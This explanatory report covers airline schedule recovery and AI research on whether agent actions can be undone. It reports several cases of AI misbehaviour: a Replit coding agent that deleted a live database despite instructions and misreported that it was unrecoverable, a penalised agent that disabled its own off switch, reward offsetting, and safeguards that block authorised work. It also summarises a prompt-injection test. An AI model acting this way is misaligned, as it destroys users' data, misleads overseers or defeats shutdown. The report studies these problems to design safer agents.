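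The company's executives had also said conflicting things. Schlangenstein and Beene (2022) reported in *'We're behind,' Southwest CEO admitted just a month ago* that, a month before the collapse, chief executive Bob Jordan admitted that "we've outrun our tools", while Watterson called the scheduling system "the best in the world". During the collapse, Watterson told staff that aircraft were available but that the technology could not match crews to them.

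The US government never ruled on the question. The Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million in 2023 for failures in refunds, flight notifications and customer service. The settlement also closed the department's investigation into the holiday schedule, according to Travel Weekly's *DOT fines Southwest a record $140 million for operational meltdown*.

Southwest eventually recovered by cancelling about two-thirds of its flights from 27 to 29 December and moving crews and aircraft back into place. It resumed a full schedule on 30 December. Murray objects that the airline chose which flights to cancel without properly checking where crews were, which at first stranded more crews.

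### When slack is usable

An airline can use its slack only if the plan leaves spare resources where they could help, and someone knows where everything is and can work out a repair in time. IndiGo and Southwest had different problems meeting these conditions.

| What a repair needs | IndiGo | Southwest |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | Crew buffer of zero | Crews available, by the union's account, but too little winter equipment |
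| A repair worked out in time | The DGCA found deficient software but gave few details | Separate programs for aircraft and crews, and schedulers who fell behind |
| Knowledge of the current state | No published finding | Crew records out of date |

An airline can suddenly lose the ability to repair its schedule in time. In an invented example, schedulers can process 300 crew changes an hour. On an ordinary bad day, 250 arrive each hour and the schedulers keep up. In a severe storm, 400 arrive each hour, so the backlog grows by 100 an hour. After ten hours, 1,000 changes are waiting, and a new one waits more than three hours. A flight that needs a new crew sooner than that won't get one. Cancelling the flight creates more crew changes, which makes the backlog grow faster.

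Faster software, more schedulers or fewer flights would shorten this queue, but extra pilots wouldn't. If cancelling two-thirds of the schedule cuts new changes from 400 to about 130 an hour, the schedulers can clear the 1,000 waiting changes in about six hours. This is probably why such a drastic cut worked for Southwest when days of smaller cancellations hadn't.

Bad records can make spare crews useless too. Suppose a repair moves five crews, and the airline's record of each crew's location and remaining legal hours is correct 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all five records are correct 77% of the time. If each record is correct only 80% of the time, that chance falls to 33%, so about two repairs in three will fail when carried out. Each failure takes up more of the schedulers' time. Repairs that move fewer crews are less likely to fail, which is another reason to change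 as little as possible.

A software agent moving a customer database can have the same problem. If it has lost track of which orders arrived after its last backup, a reliable log of changes would help, but more backups wouldn't.

### What two collapses cannot prove

Both airlines are in this comparison because they collapsed, so they can't show how often airlines with as little slack in their schedules get through a year without serious trouble. IndiGo's cancellations on the six worst days were only about 0.4% of the Indian industry's annual departures, according to ICRA, a credit rating agency. Simulations of spare time and swaps are better evidence of how much slack helps, because they can compare different plans on the same days.

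A single collapse doesn't prove that a thin schedule was a bad bet for the airline, because that depends on how often such collapses happen. The union estimated that the 2022 collapse cost Southwest $820 million. If that happens once in ten years, preventing it is worth up to $82 million a year. If it happens once in fifty years, the figure is about $16 million. We can't tell from two cases which rate is closer to the truth. The union counts one major operational failure every 18 months since 2011, but most were much smaller. The one in October 2021, for example, cost $75 million.

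These figures also leave out most of what passengers lost. IndiGo's share of the domestic market reached a record 66.3% by June 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer, so the collapse doesn't seem to have driven many customers away for long. An airline that can expect to keep its customers after a collapse has less reason to pay for slack, even if its passengers would benefit from it.

The cases also don't show how much slack would have been enough. A few more pilots might have prevented the collapse at IndiGo or only delayed it by a week. Even with better software, Southwest might have struggled when its two largest stations closed at once.

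A schedule with little slack can perform very well until something goes badly wrong, and good results on ordinary days gave little warning of either collapse. Before the storm, Southwest's completion rate for the fourth quarter of 2022 had reached 99.1%, a multi-year high. According to NDTV, official figures from before IndiGo's collapse showed it was the most punctual airline at India's six big metro airports, with 90.6% of its flights on time.

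The same problem affects the evidence that Southwest has fixed its weaknesses. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) waived the last $11 million of the airline's fine because it had spent $112.4 million on its control centre, including software for aircraft and crew recovery. Southwest ranked third of ten large US carriers for both punctuality and completed flights in the first nine months of 2025, up from sixth and eighth in 2022. The department credits the spending for the improvement, but the rankings mostly reflect days when the airline didn't have to rebuild its crew schedule. Southwest would need another storm like the one in 2022, or a realistic rehearsal of one, to find out whether it can now rebuild that schedule.

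## How can an AI planner tell whether an action can be undone?

Airline controllers learn from daily practice which changes they can undo, but a software agent using an unfamiliar tool lacks that experience. If the agent has a complete model of what every action does, it can search for actions that would restore the earlier state. Software tools rarely come with such a model, so the agent usually has to rely on someone's label for whether the tool's actions can be undone, and that label may be wrong.

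### Searching for a way back

Automated planning is the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. A state records everything the model keeps track of, such as the location of every truck and package. An action has effects, and it has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it. If a(s) is the state that results from taking action a in state s, then a is reversible in s when some sequence of further actions π leads back:

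π(a(s)) = s.

Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, call a sequence of actions that undoes the effects of earlier actions a reverse plan. An agent that looks for reverse plans can find out which of its steps it can undo and which are "committed choices".

An action is universally reversible if the agent can undo it after taking it in any state where it is possible. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) adds the idea of uniform reversibility, which means that the same reverse plan works whatever the state was before the action.

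*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) gives the example of a truck on one-way roads. If the roads run from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, the truck can undo the drive from A to B by continuing to C and then A, whatever it is carrying. The drive is therefore both universally and uniformly reversible. If a truck may enter only an empty location, the same plan fails whenever another truck is parked at C.

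An action can also be universally reversible without being uniformly reversible. Suppose an agent that can set a product's price to any amount sets it to $10. It can always undo this by setting the old price again, but the right step depends on what the old price was. Once the agent has overwritten that price, the shop's system may no longer contain it. Eiter and colleagues point out that undoing an action differs from ordinary planning because the agent generally doesn't know which state it has to get back to. The agent can solve this problem by saving the old price before changing it.

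Morak and colleagues show that finding a reverse plan is at least as hard as planning. The check is easier for actions that are both universally and uniformly reversible, because the planner needs to consider only the variables in the action's own preconditions, as Chrpa and colleagues prove. For the truck, it can ignore every package. Even so, Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) note in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* that looking for a short reverse plan of this kind is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed plan quickly but may need a very long time to find one. Eiter and colleagues suggest building a library of reverse plans in advance, so that the agent only has to look one up when something goes wrong.

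Undoing one simple action can take many steps. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*, Daum, Torralba and colleagues tested a satellite problem in which the agent switches off an instrument. Switching it back on erases its calibration, so the satellite has to turn towards a calibration target and then back to where it was pointing. The undo plan had 20 actions and 6 observations, spread over several branches, and took more than four minutes to find.

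### When the undo itself can fail

The actions discussed so far each have one certain result. In *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, Med, Chrpa and colleagues extend the definition to actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if the agent has some chance of undoing each outcome, and strongly reversible if the agent has a method that is certain to undo each outcome eventually.

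In one of their examples, someone airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the window may break it, and nothing in the model repairs a broken window, so airing the room is weakly reversible but not strongly reversible. If the window can break only in a draught, closing the door first makes it safe to close the window, and airing the room becomes strongly reversible.

The guarantee depends on the fairness assumption that each possible outcome of an action will eventually occur if the agent keeps repeating it. Tossing a coin is strongly reversible in this sense. If the coin showed heads before the toss, the agent can keep tossing it until it shows heads again, which will eventually happen, though there is no maximum number of tosses.

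*Non-deterministic Action Reversibility* (Med, Morak and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding a plan that might undo an action is about as hard as planning without uncertainty. Finding a plan that is guaranteed to undo it is EXPTIME-complete, so in the worst case the computing time grows exponentially with the size of the model.

### Putting a bound on the cost

Knowing that undoing an action will eventually work isn't much help if it may cost more than the original mistake. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) therefore give every action a cost and ask whether the agent can undo an action within a budget k.

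Their example is a shopping agent that searches for an item, adds it to the cart and places the order. Every action costs 1, except returning an item that has shipped, which costs 10. Adding an item can fail if the item has just become unavailable, and the agent then has to search again.

The agent can always undo adding an item to the cart with one action. If the item is in the cart, the agent removes it. If the item became unavailable, the agent searches again and is back where it was, with an item ready to add.

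Undoing an order means getting back to the state in which the item was in the cart. If the order has shipped, returning the item costs 10, searching for it again costs 1 and adding it to the cart costs 1, for a total of 12. If the order hasn't shipped, canceling costs 1 instead of 10, so the total is 3. But the item may become unavailable again each time the agent tries to add it, and each failure adds 2 for the wasted attempt and a new search. If the agent fails n times before succeeding, undoing a shipped order costs 12 + 2n, and n has no upper limit.

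Canonaco and colleagues measure the two cases separately:

- Best-case undo cost: find the cheapest way back from each possible outcome, then take the highest of these costs. For the order, this is 12.
- Worst-case undo cost: find the most expensive course the undo could take from any outcome. For the order, this is unbounded.

The agent has to use the worst-case undo cost to be sure of staying within a recovery budget, because the best-case cost can be low even for a dangerous action. For example, airing the room has a low best-case undo cost because closing the door and window takes two easy steps, but the attempt may still end with a broken window. An agent that looked only at the best case would treat airing the room as one of its safest actions.

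The worst-case figure can also mislead because it doesn't reflect how likely the worst case is. Canonaco and colleagues leave out probabilities because their planning models don't contain any. Suppose each attempt to add the item fails 10% of the time, independently of earlier attempts. Undoing a shipped order then costs 12.2 on average, and more than 20 in only one of 100,000 cases. If attempts fail half the time, the average is 14, and about 3% of cases cost more than 20. But the fairness assumption is false if the shop has discontinued the item, because the agent will never get it back into the cart.

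A customer who regrets an order usually wants the money back, not the item back in the cart. In this model, the agent can get the money back at a cost of at most 10, because only the step that adds the item to the cart can fail. The order is therefore recoverable within a fixed budget, even though the cost of reversing it has no upper limit.

Canonaco and colleagues tested their method on 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning problems. It found a possible undo for 900 of them. For 383 of those, it also found a guaranteed undo with an upper limit on its cost, which never took more than two actions. For another 506, it found a guaranteed undo with no upper limit on its cost. It showed that 158 actions were irreversible and couldn't determine whether the remaining 813 were reversible.

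These proportions probably don't hold for planning problems in general, because 504 of the 506 unbounded cases came from one air-travel problem. The method uses only the variables in an action's preconditions to save time, so it can miss a cheaper undo or a bounded one. With that restriction, a laptop needed about 0.05 seconds per action to look for a possible undo and about four seconds to look for a guaranteed one.

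Even specialists with a complete model can get the answer wrong. Canonaco and colleagues report that the team behind the window example had to correct its published results for two of the same 20 problems because it had called actions strongly reversible when they were only weakly reversible. Its software had also discarded outcomes in which an action changes nothing. If an attempt to undo something can fail and change nothing, there may be no limit to how many attempts are needed, and leaving out such outcomes can hide this.

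### Labels instead of models

A model of real software is likely to have more gaps. Daum and colleagues used other researchers' model of 35 operations in Amazon's cloud service. A stopped virtual machine there has no network address, but one version of the model left this out. The checker therefore considered stopped machines that did have an address, found no way back to that impossible state, and wrongly reported that starting a machine was irreversible. This mistake would only make an agent too cautious. If the model had instead omitted a setting that a restart erases, the agent might have restarted a machine and lost the setting for good.

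Most agents have much less information, only a tool's name, a short description and perhaps a few hints. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. Under the protocol, these hints are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. They don't cover how to undo an action, who has the authority to undo it or how long the action stays reversible.

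In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a more detailed label with five classes. They drafted labels for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample. MCP servers are programs that give agents access to things like files, databases or payments.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools | Reviewer agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 | 28 of 34 |
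| Restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 | 1 of 31 |
| Compensable | A known action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 | 5 of 16 |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 | 11 of 33 |
| Irreversible | Nobody can take it back or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 | 30 of 34 |

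A tool without a label or a trusted hint counts as irreversible.

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent already has the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of every change may meet the first condition, but the agent may still lack permission to reverse the changes, and others may already have read them.

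The reviewer, Sufi, agreed with 75 of the 148 labels he rated, put 67 tools in a higher class and put six in a lower one. His review wasn't independent, because he is one of the two authors and an AI system proposed nearly all the ratings, which he approved in batches. The sample also overrepresented restorable and compensable tools, because it included every one of them even though they are rare. Weighting each class by its share of the full list would raise agreement from 51% to about 74%.

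But the disagreement is greatest for tools labeled restorable, where it also matters most because an agent may use these tools to change things without asking. The reviewer put 30 of the 31 tools with that label in a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to unclear assumptions, such as whether to count people who might see a change and who would have to carry out the recovery.

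### Do the labels catch harmful actions?

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their labels to 2,158 recorded runs of an AI agent, to see which actions would have needed a person's approval. In 949 of these runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these successes to a particular action.

They compared several rules. The simplest requires approval whenever the agent writes something, but not when it reads. Their own guard uses the labels and also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because the address can contain data.

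| Rule | Harmful actions flagged | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Labels plus guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, with web pages as ordinary reading | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |

The guard flagged 11 more harmful actions than the simple write rule and made only nine more approval requests. But all 11 depended on treating a web page as a possible leak, so the finer distinctions between restorable, compensable and irreversible changes added almost nothing in this test.

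The labels didn't reduce interruptions to the agent's work either. The guard would have made more than 1.5 requests per harmless run, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without one.

All the recordings come from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers had to decide how the labels applied to the tools in them. They also didn't rerun the agent, so nobody knows which requests people would have approved or what the agent would have done after a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi say their results don't show that the guard would reduce harm in real use or that the labels are correct.

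### Restoring and compensating

Restoration brings back the earlier state, while compensation leads to a different state that the person affected accepts. Most airline recovery, such as rebooking passengers after a cancellation, is compensation.

Daum and colleagues define rectifiability, a formal concept similar to compensation. An action is rectifiable if the agent can always reach a state at least as good as the earlier one, meaning that everything that was true before is true again. In one test problem, the agent rewinds a film. No action undoes the rewinding, so the agent can't reverse this step. But the only earlier fact that is no longer true is that the counter read zero, and the agent can reset the counter. This definition works only if extra facts never do harm. A duplicate payment leaves every earlier invoice in place and adds a new one, yet the customer is worse off.

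Waghmare and Sufi found that deleting a table doesn't always fully undo its creation in SQLite, a widely used database program. If an agent creates a table that numbers its rows automatically and then deletes it, SQLite keeps an empty internal table that it had created to keep count. Few users would mind this harmless leftover, so compensation is enough here. A refund may be harder to judge, because the shop may deduct a fee or the customer may have needed the money in the meantime. Waghmare and Sufi therefore want a label to include the cost of compensation and the differences the user accepts.

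### When others have changed something since

Under the formal definition, an action is undone when the agent returns to state s, which assumes that nobody else acts in the meantime. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, and a colleague then makes change b. The colleague wants b(s), the state that would exist if only b had happened. Restoring s would remove the colleague's work as well as the agent's mistake.

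Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. An agent edited a file, and another writer then changed a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later change in all four versions of the test. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's edit and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, this method left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

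In the database test, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, so the undo was perfect by the formal definition, but it also deleted the new row. No program can undo the agent's action and keep the row, because the row can't exist without the table. The researchers' safeguard detected the row and held back the deletion.

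Compensating for a mistake can protect later work better than restoring the earlier state does. Suppose a warehouse has 100 units of a product, and an agent mistakenly subtracts 30 from the stock record. A customer then buys five, which leaves 65 on the record. Restoring the old record would show 100 units, which is wrong because five have been sold. Adding 30 to the current figure gives 95, which is correct.

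These tests are small demonstrations, with two or four versions of each case. The later change always came before the undo began. In a busy system, someone could change the file after the agent checks it but before the agent restores it, and Waghmare and Sufi didn't test that.

### What nobody can take back

An agent that sends a confidential price list to a competitor may be able to delete the message, but it can't make the competitor forget the prices. A backup doesn't help, because the sender never lost the information. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, and organisations using their system may not downgrade that classification.

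Some disclosures are more harmful than others. If the agent leaks a password, the company can change it, which makes the leaked one useless unless someone has already used it. A patient whose medical record leaks has no such remedy. Neither disclosure can be undone, but the company may still be able to recover from the password leak with limited harm.

It can be hard to tell whether an action discloses anything. If an agent changes the date of a meeting in a shared calendar, for example, the calendar might email all the guests. Waghmare and Sufi's rules classify this action by whether the agent can restore the calendar, without counting the emails. A reviewer who counts them will choose a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi say that this boundary needs clearer guidance, and they are right, because restoring the calendar won't help a guest who has already rebooked a train.

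### Who should declare an action reversible?

A tool's maker knows best what the tool does, but not how a customer has set it up. The maker also has a reason to play down the risks if it wants its product to trigger few approval requests. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the makers' hints into their own classes, the results differed from their draft labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. For 20 of these tools, the hints would have let the agent act without approval where the draft label required it, and for 41, the hints would have required approval where the draft label didn't. Because the draft labels are uncertain, these differences don't show whether the hints or the labels were right.

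A shared list like theirs saves each user from studying the same tools. But an error in the list affects everyone who uses it, and an entry can go out of date when the tool changes.

The right class may also depend on circumstances that no general list can cover. For example, whether closing a browser tab destroys unsaved text can depend on the browser and the website. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, reopening a closed tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three.

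The organisation that uses the agent can best judge these circumstances, because it knows what it backs up, what the agent has permission to change and who sees the results. Waghmare and Sufi let the organisation lower an action's class if it records the reason. If the organisation calls an action restorable because a copy is saved first, the system must confirm that the copy exists before the agent acts. Otherwise the action returns to its original class. The agent shouldn't make this judgement alone, because if it misunderstands what an action does, it will probably also misjudge how to undo it.

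An overly strict label takes up a person's time and may delay the work, but an overly lenient one can do more damage because the agent acts without asking and may discover only after a mistake that the undo doesn't work. Waghmare and Sufi found an overly lenient label on their own list, which classed saving changes in Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's files, as restorable. The documented undo worked in ordinary cases. But when the agent was in the middle of merging two versions of a project, the undo restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way. And when a colleague had saved further changes since, the same command removed the colleague's entry from the history and left the agent's in place.

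An organisation can find many such errors by testing the undo on a copy of its data, including cases where someone else makes a change between the action and the undo. Such tests would have revealed both Git problems. They would miss an email that only the live system sends, so the organisation also has to find out what else the tool triggers.

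## How can an AI planner be made to choose recoverable courses of action?

Designers can make an AI planner favour recoverable plans in four main ways. They can lower an action's score if it closes off options, block actions that seem too hard to undo, have the agent plan for several outcomes in advance, or make it ask a person before acting. The first two resemble choices that airline planners face. The score penalty is roughly like adding a plan's expected recovery cost to its nominal cost, and the block is like setting a recovery budget.

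| Design | What the designer must know | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | What the agent could still do after each action, and how much that matters | Slower or less complete work | A badly chosen weight or point of comparison |
| Hard limit | Which actions the agent can undo, and where to draw the line | Useful actions that the limit blocks | Misjudged actions, in either direction |
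| Contingency plan | What could happen, and what the agent will notice when it does | Computing time and prepared fallbacks | An outcome nobody included, or a fallback that doesn't work |
| Asking a person | Which steps need approval, and who can judge them | Time and attention | Careless approval, or approval based on wrong information |

### A penalty for losing options

The idea of a penalty comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If the reward covers only the task, the agent has no incentive to protect anything else. A robot rewarded for crossing a room quickly will knock over a vase in its way, and its designers can't list every object it should leave alone.

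They could forbid any action that makes the starting state unreachable, but then a robot cook could never break an egg to make an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the state after the agent's action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how much the agent has lost and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent breaks the egg because the omelette is worth the penalty, but walks around the vase because saving a second is not worth the penalty for breaking it.

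The simplest choice of d measures whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. But it gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next 99. Relative reachability measures how many states the agent has lost access to:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x.

|S| is the number of states. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent is already in state x, 0 if it can never get there, and γⁿ if the quickest route takes n steps. The discount γ is at most 1, and a lower value makes distant states count for less.

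Suppose a software agent has to free up disk space taken by a log file. The file can be on the disk, in an archive or deleted. The agent can archive it, restore it or delete it in one step, but can't bring back a deleted file. Deleting earns a reward of 10 and archiving earns 8, because the archive still takes up some space. The baseline is doing nothing, which keeps all three states reachable.

With γ = 1, archiving has no penalty because all three states are still reachable. Deleting makes two of the three unreachable, so d is 2/3. If β is 6, deleting scores 10 − 4 = 6 and archiving scores 8, so the agent archives the file. If β is below 3, the agent still deletes the file. With γ = 0.9, archiving also has a small d of about 0.03, because getting the file back onto the disk takes a step.

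Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extend this from states to goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could still do on goal i after taking action a in state s. The penalty compares this with waiting for one step:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, wait)|

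score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

R is the task reward, λ is the weight and scale(s) is the sum of Q_i(s, wait) over all the goals.

The log file example has two auxiliary goals, reading the file from the disk and having a copy somewhere. If the agent waits, it can fully achieve both, so each counts as 1 and the scale is 2. Archiving lowers the first to 0.9 because the agent would have to restore the file. Deleting lowers both to 0. With λ = 4, archiving scores 8 − 4 × 0.1/2 = 7.8 and deleting scores 10 − 4 × 2/2 = 6.

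The auxiliary goals don't have to include what the user really wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random for small grid worlds, and five were enough to prevent a side effect. Many goals depend on the same things, such as working equipment, so protecting a few random goals often protects what the user really wants too.

The same experiments show how a heavy penalty can keep an agent from finishing its task. Finishing ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing therefore equalled the scale, so finishing scored 1 − λ, and agents never finished when λ was above 1.

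### What should the agent compare its actions with?

A penalty can make an agent behave worse if it uses the wrong baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, which is the obvious choice, the agent can be penalised for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that tries to preserve the starting state takes the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the intended behaviour and 0 is this interference, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with this baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

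The designer could instead use the state that would have resulted if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own useful work, which researchers call offsetting. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for saving it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and brings a penalty at every later step. To avoid that penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a software agent could repair a failed server, get credit for the repair and then break the server again.

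The stepwise inaction baseline fixes this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step only. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline passed the vase test.

But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase breaks a few steps later, and by then the broken vase is part of the baseline. Both research teams deal with this by simulating what would happen if the agent acted once and then waited, and comparing that with waiting from the start. Without this look-ahead, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled its own off switch, because the shutdown it prevented would have come slightly later.

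Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of safety. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so an agent judged against that outcome gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The standard is similarly poor for an agent that has moved half of a customer database, since stopping there may be worse than either finishing the move or reversing it.

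These experiments show which incentives a penalty creates, but they don't show that it would work outside a grid world. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states, which they say is impractical in more complex environments. A system with a million states has a trillion pairs. They also tuned β separately for each test, using a score that reflected the designer's true preferences, and a company using an agent on a new task has no such score.

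### Adjusting the penalty during use

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the penalty for language models and adjust its weight as the agent works. Several smaller models score each possible action and a cautious default. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two. After each step, the system updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α).

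The loss measures the harm the action did, α is the harm rate the designer accepts, and η sets how fast the weight λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. The agent therefore becomes more cautious after a failure and needs 19 harmless steps to return to its earlier level of caution.

Overman and Bayati tested this on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. The table shows the results for one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps. A violation counts only if the agent could have avoided it.

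| Agent | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

A moderate penalty had no downside here, but a strict one removed most of the agent's gains from not always playing safe. The test counted ethical violations, so it doesn't show whether such an agent leaves things recoverable. The method also learns only from harm that has already happened. That may be acceptable for small, frequent mistakes, but Overman and Bayati say it is less suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent that deletes a company's only copy of its data can't restore it by being more cautious afterwards.

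### Limits the agent can't override

A hard limit blocks an action however useful it looks. It works best if it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, as one accident showed. Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit, had told it to make no changes without permission. In July 2025, Fortune and other outlets reported that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,100 companies. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it himself.

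Lemkin's instruction was only text that the agent was supposed to follow. A login without permission to delete anything from the live database would have been a hard limit. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This kind of limit doesn't rely on the agent to judge what it can undo, which this agent had got wrong. But an agent without access to live data can't fix problems there either.

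Simple automatic checks can also stop some bad commands. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that examines shell commands (typed instructions to an operating system) before they run. Across 9,930 commands, the program caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. But a command that deletes the wrong folder can be valid, so such a check catches malformed commands better than harmful ones.

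### Learning which actions to block

If nobody knows in advance which actions an agent can undo, the agent can sometimes learn this from experience. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies (rules for choosing actions), a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to bring everything back to the start. While learning to reset, the agent learns to estimate how well a reset would go after each action. In the simplest case, this estimate is the probability that the reset will succeed. If the estimate for an action falls below a threshold, the system blocks the action and switches to the reset policy.

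Eysenbach and colleagues counted how often the agent got stuck and needed a manual reset. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without making the agent take more steps to solve the task. A simulated robot arm learned to push a puck as well as a standard agent did, with half as many manual resets. A simulated running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets as a standard agent and ended up performing better, apparently because it spent less of its training stuck.

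The agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one, so it needs somewhere to practise where mistakes do little harm, such as a simulator or a copy of a company's systems. The method also treats every manual reset as equally bad, whether the robot has pushed a block out of reach or broken a wine glass.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimate reversibility without training a reset policy. They train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the agent's experience came first. An open door comes before a closed one about as often as after it, so the network can't predict the order, which suggests that the agent can reverse the change. A broken vase always comes after an intact one, so the order is predictable, which suggests that the agent can't undo the break.

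They prove that this estimate is at least half the probability of returning to the earlier state under the agent's current policy. If the estimate is 0.05, the chance of returning is at most 10%. But a low chance may only mean that the agent rarely tries to go back. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the bedroom, the network's estimate may wrongly indicate that the agent can't return to the kitchen. The method therefore needs an agent that behaves in varied ways.

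Grinsztajn and colleagues use the estimate either as a penalty or as a hard limit. The penalty lets the agent take an irreversible step if the reward is large enough, while the limit makes it choose again until it picks an action that seems reversible enough. In simple artificial tasks, agents learned policies that never failed and had no side effects, even without seeing the task's reward. A software agent would be a harder test because its observations may not show the harm. For example, after it sends an email by mistake, every file it can see may look the same as before.

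*Learning to Undo* (2025) tries to make these estimates more flexible. It criticises the order-based method for looking only a fixed number of steps ahead and using one threshold everywhere. Its own method estimates how often the agent gets back in practice, and adds a rollback step to limit the effect of irreversible mistakes on later learning.

### Looking for an undo before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) sets a hard limit on how irreversible the actions of a tool-using language-model agent can be. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be undone. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches these entries for a sequence of actions that would reverse the change, and scores each action in that sequence from 0 to 1. An exact undo scores close to 1, compensation with some loss scores less, and an action that nothing can undo scores 0. The sequence's score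 is the lowest of these, and POLAR blocks the agent's action if it is below 0.80. For example, if cancelling a booking means losing 30% of its value, the score might be 0.7, and POLAR would block the booking.

POLAR scores an undo by its lowest-scoring step, so the score can be higher than the probability that the whole undo will work. If each of three undo steps had an independent 90% chance of success, the score would be 0.9, but all three would succeed only 73% of the time. POLAR also doesn't simulate the state after the action, so it may propose an undo that the action has made impossible.

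Kang and colleagues tested six models in three simulated customer-service settings, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and setting. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations. In airline booking, it raised the scores of four models by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered those of the two strongest. The best airline agent's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54. In the retail setting, five of the six models did worse, and one model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21.

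In retail, customers had probably asked for many of the irreversible changes. POLAR's score doesn't account for what the customer wants, so the system will block an authorised order as readily as a mistaken one. The gains for weaker airline agents are also hard to interpret, because any safeguard that blocks many actions can help an agent that often makes wrong changes. Kang and colleagues point out that the test measures completed tasks and doesn't directly measure prevented harm.

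### Planning for more than one outcome

A contingency plan specifies what the agent should do in each of several possible outcomes. To make one, the planner has to predict those outcomes separately, which many learned planners don't do.

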